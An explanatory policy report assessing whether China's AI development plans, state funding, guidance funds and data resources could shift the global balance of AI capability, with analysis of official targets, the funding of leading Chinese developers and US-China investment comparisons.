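# Could China's national AI plan shift the global balance of AI capability, and what can OECD states do?

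## What does China's AI plan say, and why does it worry other governments?

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) in July 2017. The plan sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and its best-known goal is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council followed it with AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, government and society. In March 2026 the national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and devotes far more space to AI than the 14th did.

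Some analysts outside China think these documents show a Chinese lead in AI taking shape, because a capable state has decided on that goal and can pay for it. The governments best placed to respond mostly belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of about forty mostly rich market democracies. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, Australia and most EU countries, but not China or Taiwan.

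A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

### The 2017 plan

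The AIDP is long and very broad. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, shows that the plan has three steps, each with a goal for the technology and a minimum size for the industry.

| Target year | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
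| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the primary innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan also sets legal goals for each step, with ethical norms and some regulation due by 2020, early AI laws and the ability to assess AI safety by 2025, and a fuller body of law by 2030.

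After its targets, the plan sets out six groups of tasks. On research, the State Council asked for work on basic theory, shared technical platforms and a larger pool of talent, partly through recruitment abroad. It wanted AI in factories, farms, banks and logistics, and in schools, hospitals, courts and city government, with "intelligent monitoring" for policing and counter-terrorism. The other tasks concern networks and supercomputers, a state megaproject for AI research, and closer ties between civilian and military work. The plan predates the first large language models and lists natural language processing last among eight key general technologies. It gives more attention to brain-inspired computing and "swarm intelligence".

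The plan's section on defence, a single paragraph, calls for AI technology to flow both ways between civilian and military users, for the two to share research platforms, and for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. This applies to AI a wider Chinese policy, military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology, firms and universities serve the armed forces, and vice versa. The plan also lists defence among the intended uses of AI in its 2025 and 2030 steps. The military motive is explicit, but it is one of many, and health care, ageing, transport and public administration take up far more of the text.

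China's AI plan ranked the country second in the world in AI papers and patents, but acknowledged that it was short of original theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and top researchers. To offset these weaknesses, the plan pointed to China's mass of data, demand for applications and open market, which it called the country's "unique advantage".

The plan's translators disagreed about how seriously to take it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre wrote that the Moon landing had one simple objective, whereas the plan was more like "a Santa's list of desiderata", with little on how to achieve them beyond spending money. Creemers thought some phrases were there to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. But officials had put real political capital into the plan, and Creemers expected considerable resources to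 follow.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology soon made part of the list more concrete. Its action plan for 2018 to 2020, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), set targets of 96% average accuracy in Chinese speech recognition, more than 90% correct recognition of faces in complex moving scenes, and AI chips that perform 128 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. A laboratory can check these targets, but whether China is "in step with globally advanced levels" depends on the measure used. The money targets have a similar problem.

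### The targets and the official results

Official figures put China's core AI industry at three times its target size for 2025. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said it exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) that year, with more than 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The State Council's target was 400 billion yuan, and the reported figure already exceeds the target for 2030. The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan is harder to check, because there seems to be no official data series that goes back that far using a single definition.

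Even for recent years the official numbers disagree:

- China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) gives an estimate from a research institute under the industry ministry, with growth of 40% in 2025. That implies about 860 billion yuan for 2024.
- Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and calls this half the national total. That implies about 700 billion.
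- The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) carried a report that expected the industry to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, after growth of nearly 30%. On that reckoning 2025 came to roughly 920 billion.

Shanghai makes the muddle worse. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the city more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, up more than 30%, which works back to about 420 billion in 2024. Add Beijing's 350 billion for that year and the two cities reach 770 billion, more than the 700 billion that Beijing's claim implies for the whole country. They cannot be counting the same thing. (Shanghai may well include businesses that others would file under "related industries".)

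In December 2026 Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, again said that the industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan, and that it now had more than 6,600 companies (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). An industry growing by 30% or 40% a year should have been well beyond 1.2 trillion yuan by then, so Wei was probably repeating the last full-year figure.

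By any of these counts, China met its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for its core AI industry early. Even the lowest national figure, 700 billion yuan for 2024, is far above that. Whether China has also passed its 2030 target depends on which count is used.

Output totals cannot establish much more. The AIDP does not define the "scale" of an industry, and the totals do not show whether Chinese models are better than American ones. A company can raise the total by relabelling existing business as AI. If the total includes chip sales, a data centre also raises it by paying more for a slower chip. The totals also cannot separate the plan's effect from that of the worldwide boom in generative AI, which began years after the State Council set its targets. An industry may also pass a target five years early because the target was low.

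### From catching up to adoption and self-reliance

AI Plus is mostly about using AI, whereas the AIDP put research first. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The headline targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and a "smart society".

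It is unclear what the 70% measures. It could be a share of people, companies or devices, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, found no guidance on how to measure it. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, judged the targets more symbolic than rigorous, but still expected them to have an effect because ministries, provinces and cities would start programmes to show their commitment. That is plausible, but the pressure to show commitment also invites officials to produce things that look like adoption. The closest thing to a reported outcome is a figure for factories. Officials said in March 2026 that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, and Wei gave the same figure in December.

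The 15th Five-Year Plan extends the same emphasis to general economic policy. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Other tallies differ, but they all show a steep rise. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading, the earlier plan treated AI mainly as a frontier field of science, while the new one focuses on putting it to productive use.

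Self-reliance is the plan's other large theme. The text, as presented in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, calls for high-performance AI chips, basic software for them, national computing hubs, and datasets for sectors such as energy, health care and finance. It also calls for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out in the DigiChina forum that officials drafted the previous plan before the United States imposed sweeping export controls on chips and generative AI took off. Triolo reads the new plan as sharper and more concerned with security, with AI as the "organizing logic" of industrial change. China's policymakers have also grown more confident. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five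 years earlier the country's science policymakers still spoke of not falling too far behind the United States.

AI Plus does not mention defence, as ChinaTalk noticed, but the Five-Year Plan's military chapters call for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and for better channels through which the armed forces can adopt frontier civilian technology. China therefore seems to have left defence to the Five-Year Plan rather than dropped it as an aim.

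Assessments differ on how ambitious the 2026 plan is about AI. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, called its tone "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese developers were doing. Chen attributes this to Beijing's fear of job losses, particularly among its many science and engineering graduates, and to state funding that favours industrial automation over frontier research, which leaves AI companies to look for cheap methods and early revenue. But Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, counted the main policy terms and found that artificial intelligence appeared most often, which suggests greater ambition.

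None of the plan's 20 headline indicators is about AI. Hofman explains that these indicators shape the performance reviews of officials, whose promotion depends on meeting them. The closest to AI is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030, but this target is not binding. The plan encourages "exploring pathways" towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work, but sets no date for it. So Chen seems right that Beijing has not staked its plan on a race to the most powerful possible system. But "subdued" is hard to reconcile with the priority the plan gives to AI in general, since it puts AI into nearly every branch of the economy.

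### The case for concern

The worry that these plans could make China the dominant AI power rests on a chain of premises, though few people write it out in full:

1. The Chinese state can direct its AI companies.
2. It can supply them with data and money on a scale that rivals will not match.
3. National targets keep the effort on course for a decade or more.
4. Direction, resources and persistence together yield the best AI systems.
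5. The best systems yield economic and military power over other countries.

Elsa Kania, another of the AIDP's translators, made nearly the whole argument in August 2017, writing with Creemers and colleagues. Kania saw a detailed agenda with sustained focus and significant funding, and expected the Communist Party to direct AI in line with its own interests. Kania thought China could devote massive amounts of money, data and talent to the task and might lead the new AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". Kania also expected the armed forces to try to use the results. Kania hedged nearly all of these claims, and cautioned that moving a breakthrough from civilian to military use would "not necessarily be straightforward".

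A more recent European version of this concern comes from *Four key points to keep in view*, which Grünberg and Davey wrote for the German think tank MERICS. They argue that China does not have to meet all its targets; its companies need only do slightly better than foreign competitors over five years. A string of missed targets would therefore not refute the concern. Grünberg and Davey expect the new Five-Year Plan to be among the most consequential industrial policies for Europe.

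When the plan came out in 2017, Triolo and Graham Webster, in the same analysis as Kania, expected Chinese efforts to be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030. But they doubted that a government plan would be the reason. They thought government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead China's AI development, because private companies held the data and could pay for the talent. The AIDP itself lists "market-dominant" among its principles and leaves the choice of technical route largely to companies. Triolo and Webster also questioned what "leading" would mean, since a system that serves Chinese speakers better than any rival may not sell in other languages.

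China's earlier plans give some support to both sides. The United States Studies Centre credits Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, with real success in electric vehicles, railway equipment and renewable power, but finds more mixed results in aviation and integrated circuits. The mixed results in integrated circuits give some reason to doubt the AI plan, because AI runs on them. ChinaTalk adds that campaigns of this kind have produced disasters as well as successes, most recently the Zero Covid policy.

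The concern depends on some premises more than others. Even if the state directs very little and the targets are mostly for show, Chinese companies might still build the best systems because they are good at it. Other governments would then have the same problem with a different cause. They would gain little by responding to Chinese subsidies and plans, and would have to think about what the companies themselves need. However, the concern does depend on the claim that better systems bring power over others. If a lead in AI is brief, or if rivals can easily copy what it makes possible, China could reach its 2030 goal without much changing for anyone else.

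China mostly describes its aims in domestic terms. The AIDP presents AI as an answer to slowing growth, an ageing population and strained public services, and Creemers warned in 2017 against reading it as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". To foreign audiences, Chinese leaders present AI as something to share. AI Plus calls it an "international public good", and Premier Li Qiang, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming the "exclusive game" of a few countries or companies. The domestic aims are surely real, given how much of the text they fill, but the plans also emphasise rivalry. The AIDP opens by calling AI a new focus of international competition, and the 2026 plan refers to securing the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Chorzempa compares the Chinese wording with the Trump administration's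 2025 AI plan, which is no less combative and seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

OECD states have different things to lose and different means of protecting them. The United States has the strongest AI companies and a lead to defend. Dutch and Japanese firms make machines that China needs to manufacture advanced chips, and South Korean firms make memory for AI processors, so those governments can withhold these goods, at a cost to their own exporters. Australia has no comparable leverage. The United States Studies Centre describes it as wedged between the United States and China. It says Australia will want American or other trusted suppliers for telecommunications networks and data centres, but will have to weigh security against price case by case for electric cars, drones and free Chinese AI models.

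## How does the Chinese state steer AI companies, and did that produce their progress?

The Chinese state has many ways to direct its AI companies, and the case for concern starts from that power. But the developers of China's best models grew mostly with private funding, and the state bought a stake in DeepSeek, the most famous of them, only after its models were known around the world.

### Powers over companies

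In 2017 the science ministry began naming a "national team" of AI companies and gave each a field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba got systems for running cities, Tencent got medical imaging and iFlytek got speech. According to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, each chosen company is supposed to build up an ecosystem of other firms in its field and set standards for it. In July 2023 officials extended the idea to large language models, choosing Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba to develop national standards under the leadership of a state laboratory in Shanghai. It is unclear how much being on the team changes what a company does, since Baidu, for example, had been working on self-driving cars for years before the ministry assigned it that field.

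Local governments also run laboratories and programmes that pool resources. Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Lab in 2018, and Huawei used the lab's computers to help develop its PanGu family of models. Beijing's city government opens some public datasets to developers and expects stronger firms to share computing power and technology with others. MERICS doubted that competitors would share very much.

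The state is also a shareholder. Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies* that special commissions hold central and local governments' stakes in companies and influence strategy as owners rather than regulators. State funds have bought 1% stakes, or "golden shares", in subsidiaries of two private technology companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. Communist Party rules also call for a party branch in any company with at least three party members. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a branch influences a private company's decisions.

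Licensing gives the state a veto over products. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also polices political content. The regulator had proposed stricter rules but softened them that summer, and MERICS thinks it did this to help Chinese developers compete with foreign ones.

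The Chinese state also exerts control over foreign acquisitions, foreign investment and travel by AI staff. In January 2026 the commerce ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. The United States has barred American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that China had begun to keep those investors out too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travel to the United States.

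Most of these powers are more useful for restricting companies than for getting them to build good products. The state used them forcefully in the early 2020s, when it reduced the power of the largest internet companies in what became known as the "tech crackdown". If the state has done more than set limits, it has probably done so with money.

### From a national target to money for companies

National targets reach companies mainly through local governments. Under a new planning law, ministries and local governments must make their own arrangements to carry out the Five-Year Plan, and central money goes first to the tasks and projects named in the plan, as Jernite and colleagues describe. Provinces and cities then write their own plans. Many pay for them through guidance funds, which are investment funds that governments set up to draw capital into sectors the state has chosen.

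*The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia) counted 1,849 such funds by 2021, which together aimed to raise 10.18 trillion yuan, about $1.5 trillion.

A Chinese city that wants an AI industry can set up a guidance fund. The city government puts in seed money from taxes and land sales, and state banks and state-owned companies add more. The city then looks for a venture capital firm to raise the rest and find promising start-ups. Local governments usually expect private investors to put in two or three times as much as the fund does, and they often require the fund to invest locally or in particular sectors. The venture capitalists are supposed to choose the companies, but officials often have a say. In one survey of guidance funds, 29% gave a government finance department or asset supervisor the final approval.

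Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that 73% of the money went first into other funds. They had to trace it through as many as four layers of shareholdings to identify the companies that received it.

The central government has its own National AI Industry Investment Fund, created in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. In March 2025 it also announced a state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which Stanford University's yearly statistical survey, the Stanford HAI *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists among the year's milestones. The government hopes this fund will attract about $138 billion over 20 years, and much of it will have to come from local governments and private investors.

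Local officials want promotion and mostly stay in one post for only a few years, so they have strong reasons to announce large funds, which quickly show enthusiasm for Beijing's priorities. But as an investment executive told Wei and colleagues, a successor gets little credit for a predecessor's fund, so tends to neglect it and start a new one.

The same incentives lead cities to copy each other. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres. The head of the National Data Administration warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. Copying seems to hurt firms in general. Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu built a database of Chinese industrial policy documents and found that firms have lower revenue, profits and productivity in "follower" cities, which imitate other cities' policies, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Mapping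 Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Policy works best when cities tailor it to local conditions and coordinate it well.

### What the studies of state money found

Beraja and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on guidance funds in AI. They combined two commercial investment databases with China's company registry, and traced $912 billion of government fund capital up to mid-2023. Of this, $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies. They compared these companies with the ones that private venture capitalists chose.

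| | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Spread across the country, with relatively more in poorer provinces | Concentrated in richer coastal provinces |
| Share of investment that went to AI | 23% | 21% |
| Companies' software output before investment | Lower | About three times as high |
| Growth in software output by the end of 2023 | About 500% | Somewhat less |
| Total software output by the end of 2023 | Higher than at unfunded companies | Highest |

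The growth figure favors the government funds, and Beraja and colleagues say it is hard to reconcile with the view that corrupt or biased officials waste the money. However, a company that starts from a low base can grow quickly in percentage terms while adding few products. One that goes from 2 software products to 12 grows by 500%. One that goes from 6 to 24 grows by only 300%, but it adds 18 products instead of 10. Companies with private backing also still had higher total output in 2023.

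Private investors often followed the state. Government and private funds both invested in 4,115 of the companies, and the government invested first in 71% of them. Beraja and colleagues think private investors learn from the government's choice which companies fit where policy is heading. In support, they find that private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when government money had arrived through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies that had little software to show.

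This is suggestive, but the study is descriptive. Government funds may invest in younger companies, so they would often invest first even if private investors ignored their choices. Private investors might also value a company's political connections more than the judgement of the officials who picked it, which Beraja and colleagues leave open. Nobody knows how the companies would have done without the money. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending.

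Beraja and colleagues identified AI companies by searching the business descriptions in the registry for words such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data", and found about 1.4 million. Few of these can have had anything to do with frontier models. The data also end in 2023, the year in which DeepSeek and Moonshot began. The study therefore offers some evidence that guidance funds help small software companies outside the main technology centres, but very little on why China has good language models.

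Wei and colleagues describe the same kind of fund less favourably. By 2021, only 26% of guidance funds had raised their target capital, and only 34% had made any investments. An official audit in 2016 found that private investors supplied just 15% of the money in a sample of 235 funds, although the funds were set up to attract private money. The best venture capital firms could raise money without the government's conditions, so the funds tended to get weaker partners. Many places also had too few companies worth backing. Shenzhen, one of China's richest technology centres, shut down 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back 5.72 billion yuan.

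These findings are largely compatible with those of Beraja and colleagues. Wei and colleagues ask how many funds work as intended, while Beraja and colleagues ask what happened to the companies that got money. A programme can have many idle funds and still reach thousands of companies if the active funds are large enough. The 34% may also be too low, since Wei and colleagues relied mostly on one commercial database and acknowledge that it misses some investments. But the gap between target and result means that a Chinese fund's announced size is a poor guide to what it will spend, so the $138 billion figure also calls for caution.

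*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, gives the best recent estimate of what China's industrial policy costs as a whole. It uses listed companies' accounts and the land registry to add up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land, and puts the total at about 4% of GDP a year. It also uses an economic model to estimate how far such policies, along with trade and regulatory barriers, misallocate capital and labour. Subsidies led favoured firms to produce too much, while the barriers held production down. Together they lowered the productivity of the whole economy by about 1.2%.

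That is a substantial loss, but the estimate covers every favoured industry, and AI may have done better or worse than the average. Beijing might also think a 1.2% loss worth accepting for technology that other countries cannot cut off. Still, the estimate suggests that state support has an economic cost, because the capital and engineers that go to a favoured company have to come from somewhere else.

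### Who paid for the leading developers

Liang Wenfeng founded **DeepSeek** in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that High-Flyer was its only funder until 2026. DeepSeek therefore had no state investor when American technology shares fell in response to its low-cost model in January 2025.

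In May 2026 it looked as if that would change. Lazarus wrote that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, and others expected the state's main chip fund to lead the round. But when the round closed in June, Liang was the largest investor, putting in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Tencent contributed 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion, or 2% of the total.

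The state did get unusual terms for its 2%. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that the other outside investors received no voting rights and could not sell for five years, while the national fund kept its vote and was free to sell. The fund's stake is too small to outvote Liang, but the exception suggests that the state wanted a say in the company more than a large share of its profits, or that DeepSeek thought it unwise to refuse.

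The second round, in November 2026, brought in more state money. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that Tencent and funds backed by CATL were again the largest contributors, with about 9.6% each. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, each contributed about 7.7%. China Telecom also invested. If the round came to 105.5 billion yuan, as reported earlier, China Mobile put in about 8 billion, eight times what the national fund had invested in June.

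**Moonshot**, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was also founded in 2023 and grew mostly on money from venture capital and large technology companies, above all Alibaba. It raised more than $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion, according to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi完成35亿美元F轮融资 Pre IPO轮已提前开启*. Investors offered so much that the company closed the round early. State funds have invested in Moonshot too, though the size of their stakes is unclear. 新浪网's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026) reports in its headline that "national team" investors bought in together, and adds that Moonshot's founder had appeared four times on state television's main evening news. By then Moonshot's value had risen more than a hundredfold in a little over three years, so the company was already attracting investors and did not need rescuing.

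**Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu, has the closest ties to the state. It came out of Tsinghua University, a leading public university, and state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into it in March 2025. This looks much more like the guidance fund model, with cities competing for a stake in a promising company. Z.ai also had private backers, and it later listed in Hong Kong. In June 2026 it was worth about $95 billion, well above DeepSeek's valuation at the time.

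Alibaba funds its **Qwen** model family from its e-commerce and cloud business. The company has some official favour, because it has been on the national team since 2017 and helps write standards for language models. But for part of that period the state was also trying to reduce Alibaba's power, making it one of the main targets of the tech crackdown, so it would be odd to credit Qwen to state direction.

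Location may also have helped. Moonshot and Z.ai are both in Beijing. *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes a growing concentration of talent, capital and policy support there. But DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, so a base near the central government is not essential.

Among these developers, only Z.ai fits the pattern of early state support. At DeepSeek, private money came first and state money followed, the reverse of the order Beraja and colleagues found in 71% of cases. This makes some sense if government money is valuable because it signals that an obscure company is credible, since DeepSeek didn't need that signal by 2026.

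### How much does each country invest?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. The ratio was far higher for generative AI alone, with $163.6 billion going to American companies and about $1.5 billion to Chinese ones.

These figures leave out China's government funds, so Stanford HAI warns that they probably understate Chinese spending. To correct for this, it points to the $184 billion that Beraja and colleagues traced to AI companies, but that total covers 2000 to 2023 and isn't comparable with a single year of American investment. Even if all of it was spent from 2015 onwards, the average would be about $22 billion a year. Adding that to China's private total for 2025 gives about $34 billion, only an eighth of the American figure.

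This estimate is crude. Government funds often invest through private ones, so the same money may appear in both totals. The two datasets also define an AI company differently, and the registry search almost certainly uses the broader definition. Venture capital databases don't record other state help, such as cheap land, tax breaks and subsidised computing power. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, which is small compared with private investment.

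The largest omission is probably companies' spending on their own AI work. High-Flyer's funding of DeepSeek and Alibaba's spending on Qwen do not appear as venture deals. But the same omission lowers the American total by even more. Google's parent company, Alphabet, alone reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025. Even with a generous allowance for everything missing, the United States would remain well ahead in spending. Salaries and construction costs are lower in China, so the gap in what the money buys is smaller, though it is hard to say by how much.

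DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 raised roughly $23 billion, nearly twice what all Chinese AI companies together raised from private investors in 2025. The second round also shows how hard it is to separate private money from state money, since its investors include a state telecoms company as well as Tencent and several venture capital firms.

### Did the plan cause the progress?

The companies that officials chose and paid for are mostly not in front, which is evidence against the plan having caused China's progress. The six companies that officials picked in 2023 to lead on standards for language models did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both new that year, so officials could hardly have chosen them, but this is a persistent problem with choosing winners in a young industry. The 2017 plan also gave little attention to language technology, which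 became the centre of the field.

DeepSeek's aims also fit poorly with the state's emphasis on adoption. According to Jiang, Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Fortune (2026) reports that the company puts research ahead of short-term revenue. If the state were closely directing DeepSeek, it would presumably have told the company to build tools for factories.

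The plan may still have had diffuse effects. It signalled to investors, universities and local officials that AI was safe to support, and some people probably chose their degree or job because of it. Nobody seems to have measured these effects, which would be hard to separate from those of the worldwide AI boom.

Private competition explains more of the companies' progress than state steering does. By May 2023 Chinese companies and laboratories had produced 79 large models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of developers, including a phone maker and a food-delivery company, competing as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States had released an original open-weight model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. That count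 exaggerates the difference because it leaves out American developers that keep their largest models closed, but it shows how many Chinese organisations can build models of this size.

Some people close to the state objected to this competition. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and delegate to China's political advisory body, complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing resources too thin. He called for the state to form teams as it once had for nuclear weapons and satellites. The competition he described would not have arisen if the plan had been directing the industry.

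But competition cannot be the whole explanation, because many countries let private companies build language models and very few have produced even one company like DeepSeek. The Chinese state also helped in ways that did not require officials to know which company would succeed. Public universities trained most of the country's large supply of engineers, and MERICS cites research by the think tank MacroPolo that found China had overtaken the United States, on some measures, as a source of top AI talent. The state also built much of the power supply and the data centres, and its internet controls kept some of the strongest American products out of a very large home market.

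Chinese developers also benefited a good deal from resources that Chinese government, at any level, did not provide. They relied on American software such as PyTorch and built many of their early models on LLaMA, a model family that Meta had released for others to use.

Private companies most likely produced the progress, drawing on engineers, electricity and a protected market that the state had done much to provide. The AIDP probably deserves a small share of the credit, and guidance funds a smaller one, except perhaps at Z.ai. This judgement covers the period up to 2025 and rests on only a few companies.

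It may be a worse guide to the next five years. Frontier models are getting more expensive, and DeepSeek wanted outside money partly to buy more computing capacity. The more capital these companies need, the harder it will be for them to limit the state's involvement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, writes in its preface to Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* that state intervention is broadening across the whole economy. State investors could speed up the leading developers by paying for chips and data centres. They could also push these developers towards the safer industrial uses that officials prefer. For DeepSeek, that would mean giving up the strategy that made it worth investing in.

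## Does China have an advantage in data?

In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, gave the best-known version of the claim that data would put China ahead in AI. He argued that most of the big discoveries had already been made and that success now depended on applying them. Once a company had enough computing power and competent engineers, the quality of its products would depend mainly on how much data it had. Chinese people used their phones to pay for meals, rent bicycles and order groceries, so Chinese companies could record much of what their customers did offline. Lee compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil.

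The argument is stronger because China had no general privacy law until November 2021, and because the state can share police, hospital and court records on 1.4 billion people with companies it favours. An early lead might also grow by itself, because better products attract more users, who supply more data. The AIDP used similar reasoning when it counted China's data as part of the country's "unique advantage".

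This was a reasonable bet in 2018, when most commercial AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces or ranking videos, and improved with more examples of that job. Language models learn from very different material.

### What police video did for facial recognition

The best evidence for the argument comes from facial recognition. Chinese police forces buy facial recognition software from private firms, and a firm that wins a contract often gets access to the force's video. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) uses data on these contracts and on local police forces' surveillance cameras to estimate how much video each contract made available. It then compares how the number of software products firms developed changed after contracts with police forces that had many cameras and after contracts with forces that had few.

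The comparison matters because any government contract brings a firm money and a reputation. If firms whose government customers have many cameras improve more than the others, the video is a likely reason. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that these firms developed substantially more commercial software, meaning products for private customers rather than the state. They attribute this to firms' ability to reuse both the video and the algorithms trained on it.

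This is good evidence that state data helped one Chinese AI industry, although the study was not a randomised experiment and a count of software products is a poor measure of their quality.

China's advantage in facial recognition data probably doesn't carry over to language models. A shop and a police force both want software that recognises faces, so what a firm learns from one customer is useful to the other, but street video teaches a model very little about writing code or drafting a contract. The police also held far more video of faces than any private firm could collect, whereas the largest collection of text is the public web, which American companies can use as well.

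### Which kinds of data does China have more of?

**Consumer behaviour.** Records of what people buy and watch improve recommendations, advertising and credit scoring. China's large apps have plenty of these records, but Google, Meta and Amazon have users across most of the world, and ByteDance is the only Chinese company with a comparable audience abroad. Chinese companies also have less freedom with personal data than they had in 2018. According to Jernite and colleagues, the 2021 privacy law governs how they collect, use and export personal information and restricts automated decisions based on it.

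**Text and code.** China's population gives its developers little help in collecting text and code. According to W3Techs, a web survey firm, about half of all websites are in English and little more than 1% are in Chinese. The Chinese share is higher in Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets, but still only about 5% of pages. Much Chinese writing sits inside apps such as WeChat, whose owners block outside crawlers. Chinese developers can collect English pages and public code much as American ones do, so the shortage of Chinese text deprives them of an advantage more than it sets them back.

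Censorship narrows the supply further. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers should reject any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful by Chinese rules. The internet regulator's yearly clean-up campaigns also remove material, including writing that questions official history, before anyone can train on it. Developers then need examples of acceptable answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, reported that DeepSeek had used Anthropic's model Claude to write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Censorship probably has little effect on data for mathematics and programming, where few sources are political.

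Lee's argument still looks strong for industrial and robot data. Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and training robots requires recordings of physical work that the web does not contain. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先*, expects China's manufacturing to supply data that the United States lacks, and sees a similar edge in video, where ByteDance owns both TikTok and leading video-generation models. 祁 acknowledges that no public evidence shows that ByteDance trained those models on its users' videos. But factory data belongs to thousands of companies, and a steel mill's sensor logs are of little use to a battery plant.

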